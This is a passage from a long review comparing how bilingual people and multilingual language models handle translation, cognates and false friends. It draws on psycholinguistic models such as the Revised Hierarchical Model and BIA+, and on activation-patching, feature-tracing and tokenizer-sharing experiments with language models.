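The difference in speed is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Suppose that a person needs 300 milliseconds to understand an L1 word and 350 to understand an L2 word, and that finding a word for a concept takes 400 milliseconds in the L1 and 550 in the L2. If all translation passes through concepts, the times are:

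L1 to L2: 300 + 550 = 850 ms

L2 to L1: 350 + 400 = 750 ms

Translation into the L1 is 100 milliseconds faster, although no word has a direct link to its translation. The effect of grouping is better evidence for two routes, but it has a similar weakness. If L2 words are harder to find, other fruit names may also interfere more with translation into the L2.

### Pictures before and during translation

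Other experiments used pictures to test whether translation into the L1 bypasses meaning. In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll (1995) had English–Spanish bilinguals name pictures and then translate words, some of which referred to the same things as the pictures. If both tasks use the concept, naming a picture of a bicycle should make the word easier to translate later. Naming pictures helped with translation from the L1 into the L2 but not from the L2 into the L1, as the Revised Hierarchical Model predicts.

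La Heij and colleagues (1996) came to a different conclusion in *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation*. In four experiments, participants translated words that appeared with a colour or a picture. The meaning of the picture affected translation into the L1 at least as much as translation into the L2, and possibly more. It should have had less effect on translation into the L1 if people translate in that direction by a direct link between words.

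The two results may be compatible. Naming pictures gives people practice in finding a word for a concept, which is probably the hardest part of translating into the L2. When people translate into their L1, the harder part may be understanding the L2 word. Earlier practice in naming would not help with that, but seeing a picture alongside the word could. If so, both directions use concepts and differ only in which step is difficult.

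### Masked words and the case against the model

In *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) argued that psychologists should replace the model, partly because they thought second-language words have stronger connections to meaning than it allows. In 2004, Duyck and Brysbaert had reported that Dutch–French bilinguals took longer to translate words for large numbers, such as "huit" (eight), than for small ones, such as "deux" (two). This happened in both directions, even with number words they had only just learned. If the participants had used only a direct link between the two words, translation time should not have depended on the size of the number, so they must have used the meaning.

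Masked translation priming, in which a masked word is followed by its translation, is also a problem for the model. If L2 words have strong links to their L1 translations, a masked L2 word should make its L1 translation easier to recognise, and priming from L1 to L2 should be weaker.

Wen and van Heuven (2016), in *Chinese translation norms for 1,429 English words*, report that when Chinese–English bilinguals do lexical decision tasks, masked Chinese words consistently speed up responses to their English translations. They know of only one experiment, by Jiang, in which masked English words sped up responses to Chinese ones, and Jiang could not repeat the result.

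This counts against a strong, automatic link from L2 words to L1 words, but it doesn't show that L2 words lead directly to concepts, because a concept shared by both languages should also allow priming from the L2 to the L1. A simpler explanation is that people process L2 words more slowly, so a masked L2 word has too little effect before the target appears. In 2010, Duñabeitia, Perea and Carreiras found similar priming in both directions in people who had learned Basque and Spanish together from early childhood and knew both very well. The usual asymmetry therefore seems to depend on how people learned the two languages and how well they know them.

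Brysbaert and Duyck also objected to the links between translations. In many theories of reading, words that are similar or active at the same time compete until one wins. If "bike" immediately activated its Dutch translation, "fiets", the two would compete while the reader was trying to recognise "bike". They recommended instead adapting computer models of reading in one language to handle two.

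Kroll, van Hell and colleagues replied in *The Revised Hierarchical Model* (2010). They accepted that 15 years of new findings required changes to the model, but argued that a theory of word recognition alone cannot explain how learners connect new words to meanings or how learning history affects later processing. They also described the model as fundamentally one of word production. On that view, masked priming is not a fair test of the model because it measures recognition.

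Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, answered by surveying how researchers had used the model. They excluded papers by anyone involved in the dispute and classified 166 other empirical papers. Of these, 83 dealt with perception and 82 with production, so evidently many researchers had not understood the model as one of production only.

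Their count also gives a rough idea of how well the evidence supported each part of the model. Of 64 articles on the asymmetry between L1 and L2, 29 supported the model, 25 found evidence against it and 10 only mentioned the idea. The claim that processing changes with proficiency had much stronger support, with 19 of 30 articles in favour and one against. But the count gives a small, noisy experiment the same weight as a large one. The asymmetry is also the more distinctive claim, since most theories of language learning would predict some change with proficiency.

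By 2010, it was therefore plausible that beginners reach the meaning of second-language words through their first language, but doubtful that fluent bilinguals generally do. In a language model, researchers can directly examine the stage between reading "bike" and writing "fiets".

### Replacing a hidden state, layer by layer

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find out when a model determines the language of its answer and when it determines the concept. They worked mainly with the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31.

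They used pairs of translation prompts, each with five examples followed by a word to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word "Buch" (book) in Italian, and the other for the French word "citron" (lemon) in Chinese. Both ended with an opening quotation mark, where the model would start its answer. For each of 200 pairs, they copied the hidden state of that last token from the German-to-Italian prompt into the French-to-Chinese prompt, one layer at a time.

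| Layer at which they replaced the state | Most probable answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" | lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "limone" | lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | "libro" | book, in Italian |

The replacement had almost no effect up to layer 11. To find out why, the researchers took states from prompts made up of random words in random languages, which gave no translation task to identify. Inserting these states in the early layers did no harm either. The state of the quotation mark there seems to record little more than that an answer should follow.

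The answer "limone" is the most informative. It was not the correct answer to either prompt; those were "libro" and "柠檬". By layer 12, the copied state already contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept of a book. The remaining layers therefore took the concept from "citron", an earlier token in the prompt the state was copied into. From about layer 17, the copied state contained both the language and the concept, and the answer was "libro".

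Llama 2 thus determines the output language before the concept in this task. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, answers like "limone" were less probable, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept closer to the same time.

The order alone does not show whether the concept that appears after layer 16 is tied to a particular language. Dumas and colleagues considered both possibilities. If concept and language are independent, the model represents a book in the same way whether it has read "Buch" or "livre", and then finds a word for it in the output language. If they are entangled, the model has separate German and French versions of the concept and must learn how to get from each one to Chinese. For ten languages, that could mean 90 mappings, one for each ordered pair, whereas independent concepts would need only one way of producing words in each language.

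The independent hypothesis is close to the concept mediation model. The entangled hypothesis is more like word association, because what the language model has learned about translating German into Chinese would not help it with Dutch.

### Why averaging tells the hypotheses apart

The researchers first needed a way to transfer a concept without the output language. They took states from the last token of "Buch", instead of from the final quotation mark, and used them to replace the states for "citron". They did this at a chosen layer and all later ones, because the concept reaches the final token over several layers. If they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model usually answered with the Chinese word for "book". Both hypotheses predict this, since the model could be using either a general concept or a German one.

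They then replaced the states for "citron" with an average. They ran five prompts about the same concept, with the word to translate in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and averaged the five states at each layer. If concept and language are independent, each state is a sum:

state(German) = concept + German part

state(Dutch) = concept + Dutch part

and so on. The average of all five is

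average = concept + (German part + Dutch part + … + Russian part) / 5

If concept and language are separate, the concept is the same in every state, so averaging blends only the language parts and the model should still be able to translate the concept. If they are entangled, the states have no common part that the model can use separately. The average would then mix the German representation of "book" with the Dutch one and three others, and a mapping from German to Chinese should have trouble with it.

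The average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word above the level reached with states from a single language. The researchers explain this as the removal of noise. If the model represents a concept slightly wrongly in each language, and the errors are unrelated, then averaging five states reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In a control experiment, averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same two languages brought no improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages and not just from averaging more text.

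They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Aya's developers trained it specifically to be multilingual, so the result does not depend on training data dominated by English.

The derivation assumes that entangled states would interfere with each other, which is likely but not certain. The German and Dutch states for "book" might each push the model towards the same Chinese word, so their effects could add up instead. Chinese was also the output language as well as one of the five input languages, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the improvement.

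Another experiment reduces both worries. The researchers put averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition instead of a translation. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones it wrote when given the word normally, and sometimes closer. When the model wrote its definitions in English, none of the averaged states came from an English word. Mappings between pairs of languages would not explain how the model could define the concept.

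These results are strong evidence against separate word-to-word links for each pair of languages, but not against a route through English. If the model first turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into something like the English word "book", all the states would share an English part, and averaging would preserve it just as well as it would a neutral concept. The experiment shows that the model can use a representation common to several languages, but not whether that representation leans towards English.

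### Words that suit the hypothesis

Dumas and colleagues used words from a list of 200 things that one can draw, such as a book or an ant. They acknowledge that results might differ for more complex concepts, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

Research on people suggests that this limit matters. Kroll and Tokowicz describe the Distributed Feature Model, developed by de Groot and colleagues, in which a concept is a set of features. In this model, translations of concrete nouns share most of their features, while translations of abstract nouns share fewer. Dutch–English bilinguals judge concrete translations to be closer in meaning than abstract ones, and translate concrete words faster. Potter and colleagues' experiment had the same restriction as the work on Llama 2, because participants named pictures, and justice can't be pictured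 the way a bicycle can.

Even simple words often have several translations. In a large Spanish–English study that Wen and van Heuven cite, more than half the words did. Dumas and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding up the probabilities of all the translations in a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for "shop". This avoids marking a good answer as wrong, but it also hides differences between the three words. A model that represented "magasin" and "boutique" by different concepts would get the same score as one that did not.

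Averaging could test this directly. If abstract words share less across languages, an average over five languages should help less with "justice" than with "book", and for some words it should make the result worse. The result might also depend on which languages are averaged. Averaging over German and Dutch could work for a concept even if the German and Chinese words for it don't closely match in meaning.

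### When the concept comes first

Dumas and colleagues found that the language came before the concept, but this order is not a general rule. They report that *How do multilingual language models remember facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025) found that when models recalled facts, the concept entered the final token's state before the language did. Much of the recall was still independent of language, and the models were trained on a more balanced mixture of languages than Llama 2 was.

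The tasks may explain the difference. A translation prompt gives five examples of the output language before the word to translate, so a model can determine the output language early. A French sentence about the capital of Japan requires no change of language, and the model may need to identify Tokyo before it matters how to write it in French. But the models also differed, so a proper comparison would give both tasks to the same model.

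Psychologists have similarly proposed that when a language is chosen or identified depends on the task. In one model of speaking that Kroll and Tokowicz describe, the speaker chooses the language as part of the initial idea, before looking for a word. In a leading model of reading, information about which language a word belongs to becomes active relatively late, after the letters have activated words from both languages. Neither order would show that one language is more fundamental than the other.

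In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found further evidence of separate representations for concepts and languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, broke its hidden states into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features represented the language of the question.

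The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word that meant "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold". When they changed the language features, it gave the same answer in another language. Unlike averaging over languages, these changes affected the operation, the concept and the language separately within an ordinary question.

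The shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features specific to those languages. English was therefore something like a default for output. This fits Wendler and colleagues' proposal that concepts are shared across languages but lie closer to English.

### Languages learned together and languages added later

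The methods of bilingual research carry over to language models better than the Revised Hierarchical Model does. Potter and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues both looked for a case in which the rival routes predict different results. The measurements have to change, however, because grouping fruits together slows people down but might help a model, since several earlier translations of fruit words make another fruit word more probable. A better equivalent would be to add a small part of the hidden state for "pear" while the model translates "pomme" into English or "apple" into French, and to compare how far the answers move towards "pear" in each direction.

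The developmental explanation fits most language models poorly. In the Revised Hierarchical Model, the L2 depends on the L1 because the learner already has a complete set of L1 words and concepts when starting the L2. Llama 2 instead learned its languages together, and English dominated only in quantity. Bilinguals who grew up with two languages but used one much more would be a closer comparison than adults who started English at school.

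Developers sometimes add a language after a model's original training. Swallow, the version of Llama 2 that Zhong and colleagues tested, learned most of its Japanese this way, so its Japanese may at first have depended on what the model had learned in English. If the Revised Hierarchical Model describes such a case, removing the English-specific part of the hidden states should damage Japanese seriously early in the additional training and less later. To test this, researchers would need copies of the model from several stages, and a comparison model that learned equal amounts of the two languages together. They would also have to check that English itself had not weakened, because models can lose old abilities during further training.

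Models trained mostly on English also tend to translate better into English than out of it, which resembles Kroll and Stewart's result. A model with more practice writing English will do better whenever the answer is in English, even if every translation passes through a language-neutral concept. The asymmetry therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has strong links from foreign words to English ones. This is the same reasoning as in the calculation with milliseconds, with accuracy in place of time.

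A version of Potter and colleagues' comparison could separate the explanations. Researchers could ask a model to translate "citron" into English, and also to give the English word for a sour yellow fruit that is described but not named in French. They would then repeat both tasks from English into French. If the advantage for English is as large with descriptions as with translations, it comes from producing English words. If it is larger with translations, a direct link from "citron" to "lemon" becomes more plausible.

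## Cognates and false friends: one word store or two?

A Dutch speaker learning English already knows "winter", which has the same spelling and meaning in both languages, but may misread "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. Psychologists call words like "winter" cognates and words like "brand" false friends, or interlingual homographs. They use both to study whether a bilingual person stores word forms in one mental lexicon or two, a question that research on translation leaves open.

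Most multilingual language models have one list of tokens for all their languages, so Dutch "brand" and English "brand" can be the same token. Developers fix this list before training, so a shared token is not evidence that the model has learned a shared lexicon. To test how sharing tokens affects a model, researchers have trained models that differ only in which words their two languages share.

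### Storage and access

In *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system* (2002), Dijkstra and van Heuven separate the question of whether a bilingual person keeps the words of both languages in one store from the question of whether reading in one language also activates words of the other (language-nonselective access). Earlier researchers had often treated the two questions as one.

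The answers can combine in four ways. A reader could have two stores but search both at once. Another could have a single store with a language label on each word, and search only the words labelled English. But most of the debate compared only two of the combinations, separate stores searched one at a time and a shared store searched as a whole.

False friends alone can't show whether bilinguals have one word store or two. If the Dutch meaning of "brand" slows down someone reading English, access is nonselective, but the two meanings could still come from either one store or two. Psychologists therefore also use neighbours, which are words that differ by one letter. English "cork" and Dutch "vork" ("fork") are both neighbours of "work". In 1998, van Heuven, Dijkstra and Grainger found that Dutch–English bilinguals recognised English words more slowly if the words had many Dutch neighbours.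 English speakers who knew no Dutch did not show this effect. Dijkstra and van Heuven take this as evidence for both nonselective access and a shared store, because they expect words to compete only within a store.

The neighbour effect is not very robust, however. *Learning the Easy Way* (Winther, 2025) cites a 2018 replication attempt that found no slowing and a 2024 study that again found slowing, in Dutch–English bilinguals. A study of French–English bilinguals found no effect after accounting for letter combinations that do not occur in French.

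### How BIA+ reads "brand"

Dijkstra and van Heuven's BIA+ model, an extension of their earlier Bilingual Interactive Activation model, has a shared word store and nonselective access. Suppose a Dutch–English bilingual sees "brand" and has to decide whether it is an English word.

The letters activate all the word forms that resemble them, in either language. How quickly a form becomes active also depends on how often the person has met it. "Brand" is common in Dutch and rarer in English, so the Dutch form becomes active sooner. The active forms then activate their sounds and meanings, so the meanings "fire" and "product name" both become available. Meanings and sounds send activation back to the forms, and the forms compete with one another.

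Each form also activates a unit that represents its language. In the earlier model, the English unit could suppress Dutch words. In BIA+ it has almost no influence on them, because a language unit is connected to thousands of words and can send very little activation to each, so the reader can't switch off Dutch. A separate decision system uses this activity to select the response. It has to check the active entry's language if only English words count, but can respond to whichever entry becomes active first if words of either language count.

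Dijkstra, Timmermans and Schriefers showed how hard it is for bilinguals to ignore their other language. They asked Dutch–English bilinguals to press a key only when they saw a Dutch word, and told them that some words would belong to both languages. The participants still missed about a quarter of the rare Dutch words, especially those common in English, such as "list", which means "trick" in Dutch.

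BIA+ gives "brand" two entries, one for each language. This is compatible with a single store, since the entries compete directly. The evidence comes from a task in which participants accepted words from either language. If "brand" had only one entry, encounters with it in either language should have strengthened that entry, and people should have recognised it faster than a Dutch word equally common in Dutch. But people responded 22 milliseconds more slowly to false friends that were common in Dutch and rare in English than to matched Dutch words. When the false friends were common in both languages, people responded to them only 12 milliseconds faster than to matched Dutch words.

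Two entries could produce a small advantage without any sharing. Suppose that each entry independently takes either 500 or 600 milliseconds to become active, with equal chances. One entry alone takes 550 milliseconds on average. With two, the reader has to wait 600 milliseconds only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time:

¾ × 500 + ¼ × 600 = 525 ms

Dijkstra and van Heuven had tested only the spelling part of the model in computer simulations, and described the other parts in words. A successor called Multilink includes sounds and meanings in the program. van Geffen (2020), in *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours*, explains how it calculates the similarity between the input and a stored word:

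similarity = 1 − (number of letter changes) / (length of the longer word)

English "bland" and Dutch "rand" ("edge") are each one change away from "brand", so each has a similarity of 0.8 to it. Dutch "tomaat" and English "tomato" are two changes apart, so their similarity is 0.67. Scoring similarity this way lets the program treat near-identical cognates as related. The program has 1,540 Dutch–English word pairs and divides the English frequencies by four to represent people who know Dutch better than English.

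The program Multilink has trouble translating false friends. "Room" is also the Dutch word for "cream", so the input activates the concepts of a room and of cream, and each concept activates a Dutch and an English word. Four spoken words then compete. Restricting the output to the other language removes only two of them, so van Geffen added a component to the program's decision system to choose between the remaining two.

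van Heuven and Dijkstra, in a later review of this family of models, point out that very few theories of bilingual word processing exist as computer programs. An advantage of these programs is that every entry has a known meaning. The disadvantage is that researchers put the entries there themselves. Critics of BIA+, according to Winther, objected that its connections are set by hand and that it does not explain how a learner acquires them.

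### Cognates help readers, but false friends do not always hinder them

Bultena, Dijkstra and van Hell (2014) tracked the eye movements of Dutch–English bilinguals as they read English sentences. One sentence began "The residents dislike the winter", and another version replaced "winter" with "prison". The two words are the same length and about equally common in English, but only "winter" is also a Dutch word. The participants read the cognates faster. An earlier picture-naming study used monolinguals as a control. Catalan–Spanish bilinguals named pictures faster in Spanish when the names were cognates, but people who spoke only Spanish did not.

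According to Winther, a meta-analysis of studies on cognates in sentences (Lauro and Schwartz, 2017) found that bilinguals process cognates faster even when the sentence makes the word easy to predict, though the advantage is then smaller. The advantage is larger in tasks that require a deliberate response, such as pressing a key, than in measurements of eye movements during reading. Some of the effect may therefore arise when people make a decision about the word rather than when they recognise it.

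Some studies find that bilinguals read false friends more slowly than control words, and others find no difference. Dijkstra and van Heuven describe an experiment by Elston-Güttler and Williams in which German–English bilinguals read "gift", which means "poison" in German. Reading "gift" sped up their responses to "poison" when they saw words one at a time, but not when "gift" came at the end of an English sentence about an expensive present.

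In 2016, Hoversten and Traxler had Spanish–English bilinguals read English sentences such as one about a mason carrying bricks who crushed his "pie". The sentence makes sense only if "pie" has its Spanish meaning, "foot". At first, the bilinguals' reading times did not differ from those of English monolinguals. In later measures, the bilinguals recovered more quickly, which suggests that they considered the Spanish meaning after the English one had failed.

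The other language may be active even when a study finds no difference. In one of Dijkstra's experiments, similar spelling sped up responses and similar sound slowed them down. If a false friend is similar in both ways, the two effects could cancel out.

### Meeting a word in two languages

Cognates may be easy simply because bilingual people see them more often, and people recognise common words faster in any language. Suppose a Dutch reader has met "winter" 300 times in Dutch and 100 times in English, and "prison" 100 times in English. An experimenter who matches the words on English frequency will treat them as equal, although the reader has seen "winter" four times as often. On this explanation, known as the cumulative frequency hypothesis, the Dutch form of a cognate need not be active in any special way while the person reads English.

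Recordings of brain potentials fit this idea. In a picture-naming study by Strijkers and colleagues that Winther describes, the brain's response to common words began to differ from its response to rare words about 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The difference between cognates and other words began at about 190 milliseconds and looked very similar, though similar timing doesn't prove that the two differences have the same cause.

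An experiment with people who spoke Dutch, French and English complicates the frequency explanation. Winther compared those who had learned English through lessons in Dutch with those who had learned it through lessons in French. The results suggest that cognates helped only if English shared them with the language of the lessons. If only the number of encounters mattered, a French–English cognate should help anyone who has read a lot of French. But the two groups may have differed in how much Dutch and French they read, so frequency could still be a contributing cause.

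Researchers can count every occurrence of a word in a language model's training text, but it is almost impossible to count how often a person has seen a word. In a 2021 study that forms part of the thesis, Winther, Matusevych and Pickering trained small models on Wikipedia text in English and either Dutch or Norwegian. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, and each had a single vocabulary for both languages. The researchers varied the amount of English, the order of the languages and whether the model first learned the L1 alone. They measured surprisal on sentences from two reading experiments, including Bultena's.

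Two of six combinations gave a consistent cognate effect in both language pairs. In those two combinations, only a quarter of the bilingual training text was English, so control words like "prison" were rarer, while "winter" still appeared in the Dutch text. A model trained only on English showed no effect, and neither do monolingual people. In one of the two combinations, being a cognate lowered the surprisal of the Dutch–English test words by an estimated 1.79 bits. When the researchers added each word's total frequency to the analysis, the estimate shrank to 0.22 bits and was no longer statistically reliable.

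Cognate effects were larger in the models that predicted English less well, just as some studies find larger effects in less proficient bilinguals. Frequency could explain both results, since someone who reads more English will eventually see "prison" often enough that also seeing "winter" in Dutch makes little difference. But these models shared every word spelled the same in both languages, so the study couldn't show what would happen without sharing.

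### Four vocabularies for the same two languages

A model's vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The merges depend only on spelling and counts, not meaning. If "brand" becomes a token, Dutch and English sentences both use it. The model then learns one embedding for it, the list of numbers that represents the token as input to the first layer.

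To test the effect of this sharing, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained four small transformers on the same 400 million tokens of Dutch and English. Three quarters of the text was Dutch, to imitate someone who learns English later, and each of the two passes through the text began with the Dutch part. They collected 2,806 cognates and loanwords and 511 false friends, and chose which of these would have a single embedding in each model. The first model shared every word spelled the same in both languages. In the other three, any word not chosen had one embedding in Dutch sentences and another in English ones, apart from names and punctuation, which all four models shared.

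They tested cognates in 22 of Bultena's English sentences, each with a matched control word. For false friends, they used 32 Dutch sentences from a 2025 experiment by Huisman, in which "brand", for example, alternated with the control word "kogel" ("bullet"). Dutch–English bilinguals had read the false friends and their controls at about the same speed. In the table, "easier" means the model gave the words reliably lower surprisal than their controls, or people read them faster.

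| | Cognates | False friends |
|---|---|---|
| Model sharing all identical forms | easier | easier |
| Model sharing only cognates | easier | no reliable difference |
| Model sharing only false friends | no reliable difference | easier |
| Model sharing neither | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Bilingual people | easier | no reliable difference |

The only model that matched the people shared embeddings for cognates but not for false friends. A shared embedding made a word easier for the model whether or not its meanings in the two languages agreed. Researchers who simulate bilingual reading usually share embeddings for all identical word forms, which in this experiment gave the wrong result for false friends.

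### Does frequency explain the advantage?

Škrjanec and colleagues next used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They combined the two models in which each type of word had a shared embedding. For cognates, the coefficient for word type was −0.5. They coded cognates as +1 and controls as −1, so the difference between the groups is twice the coefficient, or 1 bit, which makes a cognate about twice as probable as its control. For false friends, the coefficient was −1.3, a difference of 2.6 bits, which makes them about six times as probable as their controls.

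They then added each word's frequency in the language of the sentence, and after that its frequency in the other language:

| Coefficient for word type | Cognates in English sentences | False friends in Dutch sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Without frequency | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| With frequency in the sentence's language | −0.2 (not reliable) | −1.2 |
| With both frequencies | not reliable | −0.6 (not reliable) |

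False friends gave the more informative result. The more often a false friend occurred in English, the easier it was for the model to predict in Dutch, even though it meant something else in English. For cognates, adding the Dutch frequency did not improve the analysis. This does not contradict the frequency explanation, because a cognate that is common in Dutch is usually common in English too, so the English frequency already contained most of the information.

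The regressions can't completely separate the effect of a word's frequency from the effect of its being shared between languages. A control word such as "prison" has a Dutch frequency of zero, so a word's Dutch frequency is almost enough to tell whether it is a control. An estimated difference of 1.2 bits between false friends and controls also remained with both frequencies included. With only 32 sentence pairs, a difference of that size could be real even if it isn't statistically reliable.

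The comparison between models is stronger evidence. A cognate such as "winter" occurred equally often in the English text of all four models, but cognates had a reliable advantage only in the two where the same embedding was also trained on Dutch sentences. So English frequency alone can't be the cause of the advantage.

### A match that the researchers built in

Škrjanec and colleagues say that the model sharing only cognates has descriptive adequacy, because it reproduces the pattern in people, but lacks explanatory adequacy. People classified the words as cognates or false friends before training, and the researchers based the model's vocabulary on that classification. A Dutch child who meets English "brand" has no such list and must discover that it means something different from the Dutch word. When the researchers trained the model with a vocabulary that shared every identical form,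 its results no longer matched people's.

The match also depends partly on finding no effect. The model has separate entries for the two meanings of "brand" and so has little opportunity to mix them up, which makes it unsurprising that English had no detectable influence on the Dutch word. People read Huisman's sentences in their first language, where the other language tends to have only a weak influence. False friends in English sentences would be a harder test, because some studies have found that they slow readers down.

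Surprisal is another problem because it depends on the probability the model assigns to "brand" before processing the word. In BIA+, by contrast, the two meanings start competing when the reader sees the letters. Škrjanec and colleagues suggest this difference may be why the models showed no interference. In sentences that give few clues to the next word, surprisal may mainly reflect how common the word is.

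Winther tested whether people expect cognates more than other words. Dutch–English bilinguals heard English sentences such as "The man wanted to buy a new …" while looking at four pictures. Two pictures fitted the sentence, and only one of these had a cognate name. Before hearing the last word, participants looked more at the fitting pictures than at the others, but no more at the cognate than at the other fitting picture. If bilinguals do not expect cognates more but still read them faster, the advantage probably arises after they see the word, and the models would then reproduce the human result in a different way.

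### Judging whether two words mean the same

In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) asked models about the meanings of words, which the reading experiments did not do. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on pairs of words, with one word in English and the other in Spanish, French or German. After seeing eight examples with answers, the models had to answer "True" if the words had the same meaning and "False" if they did not.

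The researchers first measured how many tokens the two words in each pair shared:

overlap = (tokens in both words) / (tokens in either word)

English–Spanish false friends had an average token overlap of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for cognates and 0.01 for translations with different forms. False friends also shared more tokens than cognates in the French and German sets. If shared tokens were evidence of shared meaning, false friends would seem closer in meaning than cognates.

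Mistral correctly judged 99% of cognates but only 37% of false friends, and Llama 3 managed 95% and 25%. BLOOMZ seemed much better at false friends, with 90% correct, but it answered "False" to almost everything and recognised only 22% of the cognates. It is easier to compare the models by how often they answered that the meanings were the same, which follows from the reported accuracies:

| "Same meaning" answers | Cognates | Translations with different forms | False friends |
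|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 72% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 72% | 71% |
| Mistral | 99% | 65% | 63% |

Each of these models accepted false friends about as often as it accepted real translations with dissimilar spellings. The models accepted false friends most often when the two words were spelled identically. In the French set, Llama 3 judged none of these identical pairs correctly, compared with 27% of those with small differences in spelling.

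The test lacks pairs of unrelated words with different forms, such as English "dog" and Spanish "mesa" ("table"). If Mistral had answered "same" to 65% of those too, its score on translations would reflect a bias toward answering "same" rather than knowledge of the words. Including such pairs, as Wu's experiment did, would let researchers measure the effects of form and meaning separately.

Tanwar and colleagues also asked the models to choose between two definitions of a word in a named language. For Spanish "embarazada", the choices described a pregnant woman and a feeling of embarrassment. Cognates had no clear advantage. On Spanish words, Llama 3.1 chose correctly for 74% of cognates, 74% of words with different forms from their translations and 72% of false friends, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a model chose the right definitions for two words also had almost no bearing on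 whether it judged the pair correctly. The errors with false friends therefore came at least partly from how the models compared the words, not only from missing knowledge. Comparing two identical strings may encourage an answer based on spelling. It would be useful to know how bilingual people do on the same questions under time pressure.

In a third task, the researchers put one word of a false-friend pair into a sentence that required the meaning of the other, and asked Llama 3.1 what the word meant. For Spanish, French or German words in English sentences, the model gave the English meaning, which fitted the sentence, in 60% to 69% of cases. For English words in sentences in the other languages, it gave the English meaning 62% of the time, although that meaning didn't fit. BIA+ also predicts a stronger influence from the dominant language, because that language's words become active sooner.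 In Llama 3.1, English may dominate because of its share of the training text, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Shared tokens and shared meanings

Sharing tokens seems to help in practice. Škrjanec and colleagues cite *False Friends Are Not Foes*, in which Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) varied how much vocabulary a bilingual model shared between its languages. On tasks such as answering questions, any sharing was better than none, even if the languages shared only false friends. The model need not have confused the two meanings of "brand", because it can often work out the right one from the words around it.

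The term "shared lexicon" is misleading when researchers apply it to a model's token list. In a person, the term describes how memory is organised after years of learning, whereas a model's token list exists before training and records only which strings of letters have a single entry. Tokenization can still affect experiments, as Wendler and colleagues suspected in their work on Llama 2, but it doesn't determine which words the model treats as equivalent in meaning. Dumas and colleagues' averaged states worked even across languages with different scripts, such as German, Chinese and Russian.

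Similar hidden states are also weak evidence if the words share a token. Škrjanec and colleagues averaged each word's final-layer states over 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences. In the models that used the same embedding for "brand" in both languages, the word had similar states in Dutch and English. So did other false friends, even though the states of the preceding words were quite different. This similarity may exist only because part of the shared embedding survives to the last layer.

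The frequency test that Dijkstra and van Heuven used for people is more helpful. They reasoned that if "brand" had one entry, its Dutch and English frequencies should add together, but found that they did not. In the models with shared embeddings, higher English frequency made false friends easier to predict in Dutch. By that test, people have two entries for a false friend, while these models have one. The measurements differ, though, because the people were recognising words and the models were predicting them.

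Researchers can also use matched control words to test models, if they match the words on the model's own training text. Bultena's cognates and controls were about equally common in general English, but the cognates were more common on average in the English Wikipedia text that Winther used. An English-only model is a useful check because any cognate effect it shows must come from differences like this.

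A closer equivalent of the experiment with "gift" and "poison" would measure surprisal after the false friend. Researchers could give a Dutch–English model the English word "brand", either in a list or in a sentence about a company, and compare the surprisal of "fire" a little later with its surprisal after a control such as "label". They would also need to test an English-only model, because "brand" has an old connection with burning in English too. If "brand" lowered the surprisal of "fire" more in the Dutch–English model than in the English-only model, and only in lists, the Dutch–English model would resemble the German–English readers. Repeating the test in a model with separate entries for the English and Dutch words would show whether the effect depends on the shared token.

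## Grammar carried from one language to another

Dutch and English share words such as "winter", and they also build many sentences the same way. In both, a speaker can use an active sentence ("the taxi chases the truck") or a passive one ("the truck is chased by the taxi"). A bilingual person might store one passive pattern and use it in both languages, or store a separate one for each.

Psychologists study how grammar carries from one language to another with structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence pattern they have just encountered. Someone who has heard a passive sentence is more likely to describe the next picture with a passive, even if it shows different people and things. Within one language, repeated words may cause part of this effect. English passives nearly always contain a form of "be", and often "by", so hearing one may only make those words easier to produce.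 The Spanish passive "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" shares no words with "The man is bitten by the dog". If hearing the Spanish sentence still makes the English one more likely, something more abstract than a word seems to have carried over.

### Spanish passives in a card game

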